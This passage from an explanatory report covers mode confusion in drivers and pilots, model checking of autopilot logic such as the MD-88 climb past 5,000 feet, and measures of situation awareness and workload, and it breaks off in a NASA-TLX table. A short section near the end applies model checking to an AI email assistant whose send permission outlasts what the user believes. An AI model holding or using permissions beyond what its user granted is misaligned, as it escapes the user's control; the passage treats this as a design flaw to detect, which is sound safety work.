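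Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with other evidence, such as what pilots say, know and do. They suggest that the right control action may be the best single indicator. A pilot who replaces the wrong cruise mode before the descent has very probably seen the label, understood it and foreseen the consequence, because hardly anyone would make that change by accident. A driver supervising an automated car mostly has to keep watching the road, which is weaker evidence of mode awareness because people also do it out of habit.

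### Drivers on public roads

Early studies of mode confusion in cars examined adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. In a 2003 driving simulator study, Furukawa and colleagues found that some participants predicted the car would not accelerate even though the system was active, much the same mistake Degani made on his exit ramp.

Later studies took place on real roads, in Level 2 cars, which drivers have to supervise. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) summarises several of them. Endsley reported similar confusion in a 2017 naturalistic driving study of a Tesla Model S. Banks and colleagues reported in 2018 that drivers failed to engage the autopilot properly and were mistaken about whether it was on.

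Wilson and colleagues found in 2020 that some drivers thought the car was driving itself when they were responsible for driving. Drivers often discovered a change of mode from the car's speed rather than from the display. For example, they realised that the automation was off only when the car didn't slow down as they expected. In one case, they missed an accidental deactivation even though the message on the display came with a sound. On an empty road, where the car had no reason to slow down, the same confusion might have gone undetected.

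The cars in these three studies had only Level 2 automation. Kim and colleagues, at Delft and Chalmers universities of technology, studied what happens when a car also has a Level 3 mode, which needs no supervision.

The researchers ran the study in Gothenburg in September 2022 with 16 drivers who regularly used adaptive cruise control. Participants drove a Volvo XC90 in which a driver hidden in the back seat took over whenever they switched to "Level 3". This is called a *Wizard of Oz* study because a person secretly does the machine's work. The drive lasted about 45 minutes on a city highway, with Level 3 available for about eight minutes in each direction. Participants used a different display in each direction and said their thoughts aloud. The researchers filmed them and interviewed them afterwards for about half an hour.

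They grouped the errors into trouble with switching modes and mode confusion:

| Group | What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Turning off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Switching | Trying to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 in the text of the paper, 15 in its table |
| Confusion | Taking the hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Confusion | Keeping the hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
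| Confusion | Being unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Only the last row is direct evidence of mode confusion in the narrow sense, because these drivers said they were unsure. Two of them expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had used before Level 3, but it had switched to manual driving. A driver who makes this mistake may think the car is steering when nobody is. All three cases occurred at the first takeover request, so the drivers may have learned quickly.

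The hands-off cases are harder to interpret. In two of the 11, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, apparently to test whether the car would steer. In the other nine, the driver let go. Kim and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have misunderstood the instructions, wanted to try out the system or thought they were in Level 3. Keeping the hands on the wheel in Level 3 is even weaker evidence of confusion, because the rules allow it and a cautious driver might prefer it. The study counts these cases as confusion because it uses the term broadly, to include uncertainty about the driver's role.

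The set-up also ruled out some kinds of confusion. For safety, participants could end Level 3 only by holding down two buttons, and were not to use the brake or steering wheel. They could not have had the same problem as TNO's driver, who pressed the accelerator and found that nothing happened.

In a larger Delft survey, *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) asked 838 people online who is in control after a driver brakes, turns the wheel, presses the gas pedal or receives a takeover request. Most understood that drivers control the speed after braking and the steering after turning the wheel. But respondents disagreed about the rest of the task, such as who controls the speed after the driver turns the wheel or who steers after the driver presses the gas pedal. They were more likely to expect the automation to stay responsible in Level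 3 than in Level 2. Some of their expectations conflicted with how Level 2 cars on the market behave.

In this survey, confusion meant a wrong mental model. Respondents couldn't lose track of the active mode because the question described the situation. People may also answer differently from how they drive. More than 99 per cent of respondents said drivers would keep their hands on the wheel after every kind of intervention in Level 2, but five of the 16 drivers in Gothenburg took their hands off in that mode. The two results aren't directly comparable because the groups and situations differed.

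### How the measures compare

*A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* covers publications from 1988 to 2019. Of the 218 articles it collected, only 23 specifically evaluated mode awareness. Some of their measures were taken during the drive and others afterwards, but none captured mode awareness, mode confusion and mode error together.

Researchers at BMW discuss the weaknesses of the main measures in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving* (Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues, 2020). The table below lists several of these weaknesses and others that follow from the studies above.

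| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe question during the task | Whether the person can name the active mode or predict what it will do | The question may prompt the person to check, and pausing a simulation to ask it makes the drive less realistic |
| Questionnaire or interview | What the person knows, believes or remembers about the modes | People can't report misunderstandings they are unaware of, and they forget details after the drive |
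| Gaze | How long the person looks at the road or at the mode display | The person may look without understanding, or look away because of excessive trust |
| Takeover time | How soon the person looks up, grips the wheel and starts to act | Tiredness and driving skill also affect it |
| Response to an automation error | Whether and when the person corrects a failure that the car does not announce | A person who knows the mode may still be inattentive |
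| Secondary task | How much the person does on a phone or a test screen | The person may be bored or knowingly take a risk |

Takeover time is a particularly indirect measure of mode confusion. Drivers learn from the takeover request that they have to act, which may clear up their confusion just before the measurement begins. Testing with an unannounced failure avoids this problem, but it normally works only once per person because drivers will be on guard afterward.

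A secondary task can provide data throughout the drive without interrupting it. Forster, Geisel and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement in Non-Driving Related Tasks as a Non-Intrusive Measure for Mode Awareness*, tested this with 49 drivers in a simulator. The drivers switched repeatedly between manual driving and automated driving at Level 2 or Level 3. A task on a screen needed both eyes and hands, and the drivers could work on it whenever they felt safe and comfortable. The researchers counted the drivers' inputs to the task shortly after the automation started and again before it ended.

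The drivers did more of the task in Level 3 than in Level 2, as they should if they could tell the two apart. They also did more of it over time in both modes, until the increase levelled off in the third of five blocks. In Level 2, where they had to keep supervising, this increase could mean that they were losing track of their role or simply coming to trust the car. The experimenters had also given them permission to use the screen, so using it was not clearly an error. The study suggests that the task can distinguish groups of drivers in different modes, but not necessarily that it can identify an individual driver who is confused.

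### Measuring knowledge and behaviour together

Kurpiers and colleagues propose a method that measures knowledge and behaviour separately, because a driver can know the rules for a mode and still neglect them.

For the knowledge part, drivers fill in a questionnaire before and after the drive. They rate their understanding of each system on a seven-point scale, then answer questions that test it. They describe the two main aspects of each system in their own words, and an examiner scores the answers. They also match statements about limits and the driver's duties to the right system, or mark them as true or false. Finally, they answer questions about how to switch each system on and off and about the icons, since someone who confuses the icons can easily lose track of the mode.

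How much researchers teach drivers beforehand depends on the purpose of the study. To compare two displays, for example, they should first teach every driver how the systems work, so that differences in prior knowledge do not distort the result. Kurpiers and colleagues advise against this much instruction when the study is meant to support a car's approval. Ordinary buyers may never receive it, and the test would then make the car look easier to understand than it is.

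The behaviour part takes place in a driving simulator. After a practice drive, participants drive manually, then in Level 2, then Level 3, then Level 2 again. Each automated stretch lasts about eight to ten minutes, which gives drivers time to get used to the system without tiring them too much. The two systems are hard to tell apart because both work perfectly until the last few moments of the second Level 2 stretch. The car then goes straight on where the road bends, without warning. Kurpiers and colleagues chose this as a worst case.

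The main measure is the *attention ratio*:

attention ratio = time spent looking at a given area / total duration of that stretch of driving

The ratio for the road ahead should be about the same in manual driving and in both Level 2 stretches, because the driver has to watch the traffic equally closely in all three. It may fall in Level 3, because the driver is allowed to do other things. If it is lower in the second Level 2 stretch than in the first, the driver may have carried over habits from Level 3. Comparing drivers with themselves is useful because people look around differently in a simulator, where nothing can hurt them, than on a real road.

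In a simulator study with a similar design by Feldhütter and colleagues, drivers looked at the centre of the road 89 per cent of the time when driving manually, 51 per cent in the first Level 2 stretch and 18 per cent in the second. When the car failed to follow the bend, only 16 per cent of the drivers intervened before it left its track, and 29 per cent had still not intervened when it had left its track completely.

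Drivers who behave like this in a real Level 2 car are in danger, whatever mode they think it is in. It is less certain that the falling attention ratio is a typical sign of poor mode awareness, as Kurpiers and colleagues treat it. Much of the drop came before the drivers had used Level 3, so confusion between the two systems cannot easily explain it. The second Level 2 stretch also always came last, when drivers were more tired and had seen the automation work well for longer. Some may have been checking the mirrors or instruments, which is part of supervising a car but does not count as looking at the centre of the road.

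A comparison group that uses only Level 2 would help show whether switching between levels causes mode confusion. Feldhütter and colleagues made this comparison in 2018 and found more mode errors when drivers alternated between Level 2 and Level 3. This supports the idea that switching causes confusion, but does not show how much of the 18 per cent figure is due to switching.

Because gaze has several possible causes, Kurpiers and colleagues recommend adding questionnaires on trust and sleepiness, and interviewing drivers about the failure afterwards. If a driver answers the knowledge test correctly, reports very high trust and looks away in Level 2, overreliance is a more likely explanation than confusion. An expert therefore has to interpret each driver's combined results, and two experts may disagree.

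Researchers can't let a car steer off a public road, so on-road studies have to wait for the automation to reach a limit by itself. Kurpiers and colleagues have not established that their method of measuring mode awareness is valid, partly because there is no accepted measure to compare it with.

### Confused, or breaking the rules?

In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) examine whether drivers' behaviour shows which mode they think the car is in. In their example, a driver in Level 2 picks up the phone and replies to a text from their spouse. The driver may think the car is in Level 3, in which case texting is a mode error, or may know it is in Level 2 and decide the message is worth the risk. A camera would record the same behaviour in both cases.

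Correct behaviour does not prove that a driver knows the mode, either. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is in Level 3 may still watch the road because there is nothing else to do. The display may also prompt the right action without the driver understanding why. Plum and Shi draw these possibilities as a tree that branches from correct or incorrect knowledge to correct or incorrect behaviour. Mode awareness and mode confusion each explain only one branch, the first ending in correct behaviour and the second in incorrect behaviour.

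They suggest that each branch has its own probability, which researchers could take into account when choosing a measure. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 10 out of 100 drivers in Level 2 wrongly believe they are in Level 3, and that 8 of these 10 text. Of the 90 who know the mode, one in five texts anyway:

| | Text | Do not text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused about the mode | 8 | 2 | 10 |
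| Know the mode | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

A researcher who treats texting as a sign of confusion would count 26 confused drivers when there are really 10. Only 8 of the 26 would be confused, and the researcher would miss the other 2 confused drivers. To correct the count, the researcher needs to know how often drivers text when they are fully aware of the mode, which requires some other way to tell which drivers are aware of it.

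A manufacturer could help the 8 confused drivers with a clearer display, but this would probably do little for the 18 who knowingly break the rule. Even if a study finds that a new display hardly changes texting, the display may have removed most of the confusion.

Evidence of mode confusion is somewhat easier to interpret in pilots than in drivers. The pilots who switched on the approach mode and were surprised that the plane stayed level had no reason to keep it level on purpose. Their action, their surprise and the state of the automation are all consistent with mode confusion. A driver might look at a phone because of mode confusion, but also for many other reasons.

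### What a valid measure would need

Plum and Shi know of no established standard measure of mode awareness for driving, partly because researchers define the term differently. Some mean that the driver understands what the current mode is doing and will do next. Others include knowing which other modes the car has. A driver who understands the car's current Level 2 mode but has never heard of its Level 3 mode would have mode awareness only under the first definition. Plum and Shi's *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving* (2026) was still in progress in April 2026.

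After defining mode confusion, researchers need a measure for each part of the definition. A knowledge test can show whether a driver understands Level 2 in general, but researchers have to probe during the drive to find out whether the driver knows that Level 2 is active now. The results should capture partial understanding, which is common. A driver may know that the car is in Level 2 and that it steers, but not that it can miss a bend without warning.

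The measure should also meet the usual standards for a psychological test. Different assessors should give the same driver the same score, and repeating the test under the same conditions should give a similar result. Repeating the test is difficult because drivers learn about the system from both the questions and the automation failures. Researchers may have to use equivalent versions of the test or compare similar groups of drivers.

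The hardest requirement is to show that the score reflects the driver's belief about the mode rather than trust, tiredness or willingness to take risks. Agreement between measures helps only if they don't share a weakness. Measures of gaze and secondary tasks, for example, will usually agree, because a driver who is using a phone is not looking at the road. Both will then wrongly classify a driver as confused when the driver is knowingly breaking the rules.

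Researchers could learn more by creating mode confusion themselves. In a simulator, they could show some drivers a false mode label, much as the 747-400 team did with pilots. Other drivers would see a correct label and get a reward for finishing a task on a phone. Both groups might look away from the road, but a valid measure of mode confusion should give them different scores.

Researchers could tell a texting driver which mode is active and observe the reaction. A driver who exclaims and grabs the wheel was probably confused, while one who keeps typing probably knew the mode. A driver who quietly puts the phone away is harder to classify, because the reminder may have corrected a false belief or embarrassed someone who already knew the rule.

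## Can mode confusion be found in a design by calculation?

Experiments on mode confusion require human participants, and an hour in a simulator covers only a few of the situations that could confuse them. An analyst can instead write down what the automation does and what its user can reasonably expect, then have a computer search for a sequence of events after which the two differ. A much-cited example concerns an airliner that climbed past the altitude its crew had selected.

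### The climb past 5,000 feet

Everett Palmer of NASA described the case in 1995. It came from a study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed *altitude capture*, the autopilot function that ends a climb at the chosen altitude. He also set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute.

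As the plane passed 4,000 feet, he pressed a button that makes it climb at whatever rate keeps its airspeed constant. Three seconds later, the plane was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to start levelling off. The autopilot automatically switched to a mode for this and disarmed altitude capture, since the new mode was now performing that function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to raise the climb rate to about 4,000 feet per minute. This switched the autopilot from the levelling-off mode to an ordinary climb with no upper limit.

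As the plane passed its target altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He set the autopilot to hold altitude, and the plane levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded.

His explanation was wrong, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign was that "ALT" disappeared from a small display window a tenth of a second before he turned the wheel. If he had turned it a moment earlier, the plane would have climbed faster but still stopped at 5,000 feet.

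### Two state machines

A *state machine* is a list of a system's possible states and the events that move it from one to another. Andre and Degani's five levels of cruise control become a state machine once someone adds the buttons and pedals that lead from each level to the next.

In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) draw a state machine to show how a pilot might plausibly understand the autopilot. It has three states: capture active, capture not active, and holding altitude. In this view, the capture button switches between the first two states. Changing the climb setting affects how the plane climbs but not whether it will stop at the chosen altitude. When the plane reaches that altitude with capture active, it starts holding it.

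The real autopilot has a fourth state, because an active capture can be either waiting or already levelling the plane off. A good mental model leaves out details the pilot does not need, so this difference could be harmless. To check, Rushby and colleagues merge the two kinds of active capture into one state and compare the resulting diagram with that of the mental model. The autopilot's diagram has one extra arrow, which shows a change to the climb setting taking the autopilot from "capture active" to "capture not active". The captain caused this transition by turning the wheel.

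Comparing diagrams by eye works for three or four states. For larger systems, analysts use *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a model can reach and tests whether a given statement is true in each one. A statement that must be true in every state is an *invariant*. If an invariant is false in any state, the program prints the events that led there, called a *counterexample*. Unlike a simulation, which follows one course of events at a time, a model checker covers all of them.

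### Rushby's calculation

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, did this for Palmer's case with Murphi, a program from Stanford University. He described the autopilot with two variables and the pilot's belief with a third:

| Variable | Meaning | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| pitch_mode | How the autopilot controls the climb | vert_speed (at a set climb rate), ias (at a set airspeed), alt_cap (levelling off), alt_hold (holding altitude) |
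| capture_armed | Whether altitude capture is armed | true, false |
| ideal_capture | Whether the pilot expects the plane to stop at the chosen altitude | true, false |

Six rules describe what can happen. The first four events in the table are pilot actions, and the last two depend on the plane's altitude.

| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| VSPD: pilot selects a climb rate | pitch_mode becomes vert_speed | None |
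| IAS: pilot selects an airspeed | pitch_mode becomes ias | None |
| HLD: pilot selects altitude hold | pitch_mode becomes alt_hold | None |
| ALT CAPTURE: pilot presses the capture button | capture_armed switches between true and false | ideal_capture switches too |
| near: plane gets close to the chosen altitude | If capture_armed is true, pitch_mode becomes alt_cap and capture_armed becomes false | None |
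| arrived: plane reaches the chosen altitude | If capture_armed is true or pitch_mode is alt_cap, pitch_mode becomes alt_hold and capture_armed becomes false | ideal_capture becomes false |

The rules contain no climb rates and no altitudes in feet, and they allow impossible sequences, such as the plane arriving at an altitude before getting near it. Rushby left out this detail on purpose. If the program finds no error in any sequence the rules allow, there is none in the sequences that can really occur. If it reports an error that could never happen, the analyst can add the detail needed to rule it out.

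The invariant states when belief and reality agree:

ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)

In other words, the pilot should expect the plane to stop at the chosen altitude exactly when it is going to, either because capture is armed or because the plane is already levelling off. Murphi found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a PC of the time:

| Step | Event | pitch_mode | capture_armed | ideal_capture | Invariant |
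|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | vert_speed | false | false | Holds |
| 2 | ALT CAPTURE | vert_speed | true | true | Holds |
| 3 | near | alt_cap | false | true | Holds |
| 4 | VSPD | vert_speed | false | true | Fails |

At step 4, the pilot still expects the plane to level off, but capture is not armed and the plane is no longer levelling off. The same thing happened to the captain. He also used the airspeed button, which the program left out, but this made no difference.

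### Repairs that caused new surprises

Leveson and Palmer had already analysed the case by hand and proposed a repair: keep capture armed until the autopilot switches to holding altitude. Rushby made this change to his rules and ran Murphi again. The captain's problem was gone, but the program found a new one that takes only two events. The pilot arms capture and then selects altitude hold, perhaps to pause the climb. The repaired autopilot then disarms capture, but the pilot still expects it to be armed. If the pilot resumes the climb, the plane will again fail to stop climbing.

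Rushby undid that part of the repair, so that holding altitude only suspended capture. On the next run, Murphi found that a pilot could arm capture, get near the chosen altitude and press the capture button again to cancel it. The pilot would believe that capture was off, but the plane would continue to level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling off, and Murphi found no more errors.

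The final version has only 7 reachable states, which a reader can check by hand. Six are the three ordinary pitch modes, each with capture on or off, and the seventh is levelling off with capture on. Murphi applied all six rules in every state, except the rule for the button that is blocked in the seventh, for a total of 41 rule applications.

However, this success depends on the assumption that the pilot knows the capture button does nothing during levelling off, although the original mental model had no levelling-off mode. A single rule describes the button's effect on both the autopilot and the pilot's belief, so when Rushby blocked the rule, he blocked both effects. A real pilot who didn't know that the button does nothing during levelling off could press it and wrongly believe that capture was off, which is the surprise the change was meant to remove.

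This is a good reason to describe the machine and the mental model separately, as Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) recommend in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*. They report that Rushby later came to the same view.

### A forgetful pilot and an indicator light

So far, the imagined pilot has had a perfect memory. To model a forgetful pilot, Rushby added a rule called "whoops", which can switch ideal_capture to the wrong value at any time. As expected, Murphi then found numerous errors.

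Rushby next gave the autopilot a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. In the model, each pilot action now begins by setting ideal_capture to match the light. He also required belief and reality to agree only after each action, rather than at every moment, because a pilot who has forgotten something but hasn't acted since isn't yet in trouble. With these changes, Murphi found no errors. The design is therefore free of this kind of surprise for a forgetful pilot who always follows the light, and for a pilot who never forgets.

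Real pilots do not always look, as the Boeing research on missed label changes showed. In the model, reading the light and acting on it also happen at the same instant, but in Palmer's case the display changed a tenth of a second before the captain acted, too late for anyone to respond. The repaired autopilot would have protected him anyway, because it keeps capture armed while levelling off.

Asaf Degani, the driver in the cruise control incident, and Michael Heymann studied displays more generally. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Degani and Heymann model the machine and the user's mental model separately, combine the two and search for states that indicate mode confusion. In an "error" state, the user and the machine are in different modes. In a "blocking" state, the machine can make a mode change missing from the user's model. In an "augmenting" state, the user expects a change that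 the machine won't make. Degani and Heymann also propose an algorithm that generates the interface and the matching information for the user manual.

Degani's own car would have failed such a check, because its controls looked the same at level two and level four.

### Leveson's list of confusing design features

An analyst can also search a design for features that have confused people before, which doesn't require a full mental model. Leveson and colleagues drew up a list of six, partly based on Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots:

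| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same number on a display can mean two different things |
| Inconsistent behaviour | One of two similar messages requires the pilot to act and the other does not |
| Indirect mode change | The MD-88 autopilot starts levelling off without a command |
| Lack of feedback | Degani's car does not show that the cruise control is on |
| Limits on the operator's authority | TNO's BMW ignores the accelerator unless the driver is holding the wheel |
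| Unintended side effect | Changing the climb rate also cancels the altitude limit |

An ambiguous display probably contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. The pilots wanted the plane to go down at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have been about 1,000 feet per minute. The "3.3" on their display instead stood for a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, more than three times as fast.

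In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues applied the list to the descent logic of a flight management system. They based their example on the pilot's guide to the MD-11 but invented many details, so it does not describe the real aircraft. In the example, if the plane goes too fast as it approaches an altitude with a speed limit, the system stops the descent by itself and resumes it once the plane has slowed. A message about the speed appears on one screen, but the mode label doesn't change. They also found the system's messages inconsistent, because the pilot has to use the speed brakes when it displays "add drag" but can leave the correction to the system when it displays "reduce drag".

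Leveson's group had hoped to find such problems in a formal description of the software alone. After working on Palmer's case, they concluded that they also needed a simple model of how the user sees the software. An analyst can use a list of features to identify every automatic mode change, but many of these changes are useful and expected. The analyst can tell which are dangerous only by knowing what the pilot expects.

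### A check by an avionics company

Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) turned several of these features into automated checks in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*. Miller worked at Rockwell Collins, a maker of flight electronics, and the others at the University of Minnesota. They analysed a specification that was representative of real flight guidance systems but did not belong to a product in service.

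The researchers used the tools to explore the design rather than to confirm that it was correct. For example, they wanted to find every way the system could enter "roll" mode, a default that pilots never select directly. People familiar with the specification had listed 19 ways. The researchers used the tools to try to prove that there were no others, and each failed attempt pointed to a case missing from the list. The final list had 21 entries. Some of the original 19 also needed correcting, because they didn't hold if a pilot pressed two switches at the same time.

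The researchers used a similar method to find *hidden modes*, which change how the system responds but do not appear on the display. They worked out everything that happens when a pilot presses the switch for the flight director, which shows guidance on the pilot's screen. Whether the press also turns off the mode labels depends in part on whether the other pilot's flight director is on, which the pilot can see only by looking across at the other display.

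Joshi and colleagues thought that this hidden mode was probably not a significant source of confusion, and that neither of the two additional ways into roll mode was surprising in hindsight. Their study is good evidence that experts overlook things an exhaustive search finds, but it is not good evidence that these omissions would endanger a flight. They would leave that judgement to pilots, engineers and human factors specialists.

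### Defining mode confusion mathematically

Rushby's invariant requires the pilot's belief to match the autopilot's state exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that this is stricter than necessary. Someone who dials a phone number expects to hear either a ringing tone or a busy tone, but would be surprised to hear no tone at all or to have their own phone ring.

They therefore define mode confusion by *refinement*, a relation that computer scientists use to test whether a program meets its specification. Here, the user's mental model is the specification and the machine has to meet it. A *trace* is a sequence of events that can occur. A *failure* is a trace together with a set of events that may not happen after it, even though the user might be waiting for them. There is no mode confusion if both of these conditions hold:

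traces(machine) ⊆ traces(mental model)

failures(machine) ⊆ failures(mental model)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The first condition rules out events that the user thought impossible. The second rules out cases in which nothing happens although the user was sure something would. Both sides include only behaviour that matters for safety, and the machine's side describes its behaviour as the user perceives it. A mode is everything the machine might do from now on that matters for safety.

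In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002), an earlier version of this work, Bredereke and Lankenau give the example of a cordless phone that rings in its cradle. Lifting the phone answers the call, but many people then press the button as usual and cut the caller off. They expect the button to connect the call, so their mental model rules out what the phone does.

The later paper uses the definition to separate four causes of mode confusion. Users may misunderstand how the machine works, overlook a detail that matters for safety, fail to perceive an event, or lose track of the mode despite knowing the rules. Degani's lapse on the motorway is an example of the fourth cause. The captain in Palmer's case may not have known that levelling off disarms capture, or he may have known but had no time to see it happen.

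One weakness of the definition is that users who think the machine might do anything never count as confused. A pilot who believed that altitude capture might disarm at any moment would satisfy both conditions but would have to watch the altitude constantly. Bredereke and Lankenau recognise that people can't always keep track of many possibilities, so they recommend making the machine predictable and signalling any choice it makes. Rushby suggests measuring the burden by finding the simplest mental model that can track the machine's behaviour. If even that model needs many states, the design may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

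Bredereke and Lankenau applied their definition to Rolland, a powered wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user points a joystick in the desired direction. The wheelchair enters its avoidance mode automatically, so users may not notice and may keep the joystick where it was. To keep them from heading the wrong way after passing the obstacle, the software returns the wheelchair to its original heading. An automated analysis of the obstacle avoidance revealed several mode confusion problems, which the researchers resolved.

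### What the calculations leave out

Rushby knew about the captain's surprise before he wrote his rules, and he said he had no idea whether they matched the real autopilot. Campos and Harrison (2001), in *Model Checking Interactor Specifications*, point out that an analysis guided by hindsight can explain a known problem but cannot predict one. They modelled the same case with another model checker to show how designers could use small, partial models early on. The surprises in the repaired autopilot and the two entries missing from the experts' list are better evidence that model checking can predict problems, because nobody had given the program any information about them.

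The mental model is also an assumption. Analysts can derive one from training materials, interviews or observation, but people learn, forget and simplify. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) still lists extracting an accurate mental model as a challenge. Bredereke and Lankenau quote Rushby's answer that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could fit them. This is a reasonable defence of using a generic model to find bad designs, but a design that passes the analysis with one mental model could still surprise a pilot who has another.

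Attention and memory are harder to include. The "whoops" rule shows what can happen after a pilot forgets, but not when or why pilots forget. Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, added fatigue and reaction time to a model of drivers using adaptive cruise control in a convoy. They took figures from experiments, but no experiment showed how to combine the figures, so they had the program try several formulas. If the cars kept a safe distance under all of them, the choice of formula did not matter. They did not validate their driver model, so the results are only as reliable as its assumptions.

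Quantities that vary continuously cause a different problem, because they can create too many states to search. Rushby avoided this by recording only whether the plane was near its target altitude. Such simplifications are not always enough. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) studied an incident on Tarom flight 381 in which an Airbus speed protection function surprised the pilots. They combined model checking with simulation because the system was difficult to analyze with model checking alone.

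Even a correct counterexample shows only that a confusing sequence is possible, and most of the models that Wang and Pinto surveyed cannot handle probabilities. Researchers can test how people respond to the sequence by turning it into a simulator probe like those of Sarter and Woods. Where training or company procedures may contribute to the confusion, STPA can cover more than a pair of state machines can. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA for this purpose.

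### Systems that learn their behaviour

An analyst can model the MD-88 autopilot by copying the rules its engineers wrote, but nobody wrote comparable rules for how a language model will respond to a request or how a neural network will steer a car. If a mode is defined as all the safety-relevant things a system might do from now on, an AI agent may enter a different mode with each document it reads. The list of modes would be far too long for a designer to write or a user to learn.

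But ordinary software often surrounds the learned part and determines what it may do and when a person takes over. This software can have few enough states to check. Suppose an email assistant asks before sending anything but has a button that lets it send without asking "for this task". The user thinks this permission ends with the task, but the software keeps it until the user closes the window. The invariant could be that the assistant never has a permission that the user thinks has ended. A model checker would find that this invariant fails when the user presses the button and the task then ends.

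The rules can allow the language model to attempt any action at any time, just as Rushby's rules allowed the plane to arrive before it was near, so the analyst doesn't have to predict what the model will write. If the search finds no error, the result holds for anything the model attempts, as long as the surrounding software enforces the permission and doesn't rely on a written instruction that the model may fail to follow.

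The same approach would suit the handover logic of an automated car, even if its steering is machine-learned. An analyst who wrote down a driver's expectation that the accelerator always works would immediately find that it conflicts with Personal Pilot in TNO's BMW, but someone would first have to think of that expectation. The check also could not show whether the driver foresees which bends the car will fail to follow.

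Rushby, Joshi and colleagues, and Bredereke and Lankenau all analysed conventional control software. Their results make it plausible that checking an AI agent's permissions would find real mistakes, but they don't show that anyone has done this or how many mistakes it would find.

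## How are attention, workload and reliance measured?

To measure how attentive people are, how hard they are working and how readily they accept an automated system's advice, researchers question them, track their eyes and bodies, and record what they do with the advice. The results often disagree, even between instruments meant to measure the same thing. A model checker can't make these measurements, although it can find a sequence of events that would mislead an inattentive pilot.

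### Freezing the simulation to ask questions

Mica Endsley, the engineer who defined situation awareness as perceiving, understanding and anticipating, also developed the best-studied way to measure it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the participant about all three levels. If Degani's drive had been simulated, an experimenter could have stopped it on the exit ramp and asked him how fast the car was going, what would control its speed next, and how fast it would be going in five seconds. He might well have got only the first answer right. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record or with fully informed experts' answers, and scores each question or level separately.

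In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions one at a time while the task continues. Participants can postpone a question until they have time and look for the answer on their displays. The experimenter records the response time as well as the answer, because people who already know the answer, or know where to find it, usually reply faster.

Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi compared the evidence for 38 instruments in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws on 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies. They found the most evidence for SAGAT and suggested it as current best practice. Much of that evidence comes from one meta-analysis, Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), which found that SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies,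 and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM detected the expected difference in 64 per cent of studies.

Endsley was assessing her own method, and the calculation treats every expected difference as real. If a new display did not improve awareness, an instrument that correctly showed no improvement would be counted as having missed one. The evidence on reliability is also limited. In one study of nursing students, a statistic for how consistently the questions measure the same thing ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

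SPAM and SAGAT can both disturb the task. Endsley reports that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in six of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. Other reviewers still call SAGAT intrusive because a freeze may change what people pay attention to. Researchers also cannot freeze a real operation on a patient.

Asking people to rate their own awareness after the task is much easier, but most studies have found no significant correlation between these ratings and the answers to probes. In one study that also recorded confidence, people who rated their awareness more highly tended to be more confident but less accurate.

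In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Mantua (2023) notes that systems under test often have to maintain or improve their operators' situation awareness, but that there is no single standard way to measure it. The choice of instrument can therefore decide whether a system passes a test.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. People can fully understand a situation and still lack the skill or time to deal with it, so a high awareness score can't replace a test of performance.

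### Rating workload with NASA-TLX

*Mental workload* is roughly how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. The standard questionnaire for it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland developed it from ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, as they describe in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*. After a task, the person rates six factors on scales from 0 to 100, then chooses the factor in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times the person chose it.

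Here are some invented ratings from an operator who has just dealt with a burst of alarms:

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
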